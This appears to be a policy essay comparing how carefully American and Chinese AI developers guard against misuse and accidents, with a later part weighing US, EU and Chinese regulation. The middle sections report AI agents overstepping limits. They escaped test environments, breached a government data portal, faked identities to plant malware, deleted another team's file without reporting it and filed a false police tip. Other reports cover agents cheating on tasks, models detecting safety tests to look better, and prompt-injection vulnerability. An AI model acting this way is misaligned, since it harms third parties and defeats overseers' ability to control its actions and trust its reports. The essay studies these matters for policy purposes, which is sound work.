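Publishing a model's weights also weakens the other safeguards. A user who runs the model on a private machine can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't watch for misuse or ban anyone. On this measure, the leading Chinese developers clearly do less to prevent misuse than Anthropic or OpenAI, which keep their best models on their own servers. But Nvidia, Amazon and Mistral also publish weights.

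Moonshot has tried a safeguard that survives the publication of a model's weights better than refusals do. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. By Moonshot's account, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported that month. Users can't extract knowledge the model never learned, though anyone with suitable data could train it in. The effect was modest, since the previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still published the weights of a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. But Moonshot competes on test scores and accepted a lower one, and it did more than Chinese law appears to require.

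Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the guardrails on American models got in the way, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A model that refused every request would look very careful but be useless to defenders. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tries to allow for this by also scoring how well models answer harmless requests.

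### How the models behave

Gray Swan tested 20 models, including Chinese ones, for cheating on tasks, running each through 25 scenarios several times. The Chinese models ranked in the lower half. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

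| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (lowest) | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, including ones from Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (highest) | 62.8% |

The two worst models were American, and one was from Google, whose newest models did fairly well. The error margins are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but a gap between 4 and 40 percent is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

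Open-weight models also did worse than closed ones at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported the results in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeded was 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 2.3 percent for the best Gemini 4 model. Nvidia's open-weight model did worst, at 94.3 percent. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to such attacks than leading American ones. These results suggest that whether a model is open or closed matters at least as much as which country it comes from.

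Even the most careful developers' models cheat when a task is hard enough. UK AISI looked for forbidden actions in its hacking tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models and found that every model took them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

All of these tests may make the models look better behaved than they are, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, ran a version of Anthropic's misalignment test and found that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers in 60 percent of cases, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 in 39 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Both are older models, but a low cheating rate would be weak evidence that a model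 behaves well elsewhere if it can spot tests.

### Incidents and who reports them

The worst publicly known accidents of 2026 involved the companies that score best on paper. By Fortune's count, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government heard about it only in September. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and the British institute disclosed further escapes on the same day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

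Anthropic reported in October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. One model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who learned of it two months later.

Moonshot has had an accident too. Its Kimi K3 model broke out of a British government test environment, according to the American security company Frontier Security, cited in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The newspaper also reports similar escapes by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

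Counting reported incidents makes companies that disclose them look less careful. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents, watches them and publishes what went wrong will report more incidents than one that does none of this. American companies' models are also more capable than Chinese ones, so they can cause more trouble. OpenAI let outsiders investigate its July incident, and Redwood Research, a safety research group that took part, called this an excellent precedent. The group's findings were unflattering, since about 700 agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI's other incidents show that disclosure can come months late, and a uniform reporting deadline such as New York's 72 hours would help most with those delays.

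METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows how little even the highest-ranked company can prove about the safety of its models. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the main reason for the low risk will weaken as Anthropic makes its models more capable.

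Anthropic gave METR unpublished examples, some of which made Anthropic's monitoring look worse than the public evidence had. No Chinese developer in the index has given reviewers comparable material to criticise. So the leading American developers are more careful than Chinese developers, but not careful enough for anyone to be confident that their next few generations of models will be safe.

### If American rules cost the lead

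A uniform American rule binds careless American developers as well as careful ones. The fair comparison is therefore between all American developers under the rule and the Chinese developers who might overtake them, not between Anthropic and DeepSeek as they are now.

The three companies that the index ranks highest now lead, and Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are the most likely to replace them. These four take fewer precautions on frameworks, testing and the release of weights. The fourth claim in the argument against rules, that Chinese leaders would be less careful, is therefore probably true of today's companies. It is less certain for the future, because a company that trails has less reason to worry about what its models can do and might take more care if it led. Moonshot's filtering of its training data and Z.ai's two weeks of safety work before publishing GLM-5.3 both date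 from the second half of 2026, when their models had become much better at hacking. However, two voluntary steps are weak evidence of a trend.

Even if the claim is true, losing the lead would not necessarily make an accident in China more likely. An American delay does not bring forward the date on which a Chinese developer reaches a dangerous level of ability, and it may push that date back, since Chinese developers copy American models. Extra customers and revenue could speed Chinese developers up a little, but the main loss would be the period in which only the more careful developers have that ability. This period gives defenders a head start. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and selected organisations could use it defensively before a Chinese developer had anything similar.

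This loss has to be weighed against the gain from making careless American developers safer. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some leading developers already use. A law based on it would require few changes at Anthropic and OpenAI but many at xAI. It could even help the more careful companies compete within the United States, because their less careful rivals would have to adopt the same defences. The disclosure laws do much less to improve safety, as xAI's D grade for its published framework shows.

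The comparison looks worst for a long pause. A pause that outlasted the American lead would stop both careful and careless American work, and a Chinese developer without a published safety framework could be the first to build a system that improves itself. The pause would remove the risk of an American accident while it lasted, which is a large benefit if METR's doubts about Anthropic are justified. But anyone who supports a long pause without Chinese participation has to argue that this benefit outweighs the danger from the developers who continue.

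If Anthropic held back alone, it would lose ground mostly to American rivals, including xAI, which scores below Z.ai and Alibaba. Only a uniform rule would bind xAI too.

### If European rules slow Mistral

Mistral has the lowest score in the index, so by this measure any other company in the index that took its customers would be more careful. That includes the American companies that would gain most, and DeepSeek, which scored only slightly higher than Mistral. Reviewers said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and that its models did poorly on safety tests.

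Mistral's models are far behind the frontier, so its lack of a framework endangers fewer people than the same gap would at OpenAI. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so its practices may improve as the Commission starts to enforce the law. But the evidence doesn't suggest that Europe would be moving business from a careful developer to careless ones. A switch from Mistral to open-weight Chinese models would probably change little, because customers would still run models on their own machines, beyond any developer's control.

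### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials could make the same argument about American developers. If Beijing held its own developers back, American companies would extend their lead, and officials might reasonably ask whether those companies are careful. American AI agents have attacked a real company and a government portal, and four American developers have weakened their promises to pause. China's state security minister has already named Mythos as a danger to Chinese infrastructure.

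The official would be wrong about published safety work, since every Chinese developer in the index scores well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The official has a better case about the harm an accident could do, because the developer with the most capable models and the most agents running can cause the most damage, and for now that developer is American. A more careful company can still be more dangerous than its rivals, just as a well-run nuclear plant can threaten more people than a badly run coal plant. An American who worries about careless Chinese developers and a Chinese official who worries about American ones could both be right, which is a reason for the two governments to share incident reports and tests even if neither slows down.

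### Accidents and governments

Much of the fear of a Chinese lead is about deliberate use rather than accidents. Amodei, Cruz and OpenAI worry about what the Chinese government would do with AI that works as intended. Measuring how careful developers are doesn't address that worry. A Chinese developer with an A in every area of the index would still alarm Amodei, perhaps even more, because a model that reliably obeys its owner carries less risk of loss of control but is also more useful for surveillance or war.

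The same worry applies to the United States, though less strongly for those who trust its courts and elections. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models and have since reversed those bans. Anthropic still refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. xAI has said it will deploy its systems for the military "without ideological constraints". American officials accuse the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek of supporting the Chinese armed forces, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. American companies again differ widely, but for military work a government that wants a less scrupulous supplier can choose one.

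Whether developers' carelessness matters to the case against regulation depends on whether an opponent fears accidents or the Chinese state. An opponent who fears accidents should weigh the carelessness of Chinese developers against the effect a rule would have on xAI and other domestic developers, and should want better evidence about Moonshot. If the fear is of the Chinese state, the opponent can ignore these questions, but then shouldn't argue that Chinese rivals are careless.

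The two fears even lead to opposite conclusions about open weights. Publishing a powerful model is careless by the standards used here, because terrorists and criminals can download it. But it reassures anyone who fears domination by Beijing, since American companies and armed forces can run Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as Chinese ones can, and nobody can switch off their copies. If the export list China is drafting ended open releases of its best models, criminals would find those models harder to misuse, but the Chinese government would have them to itself.
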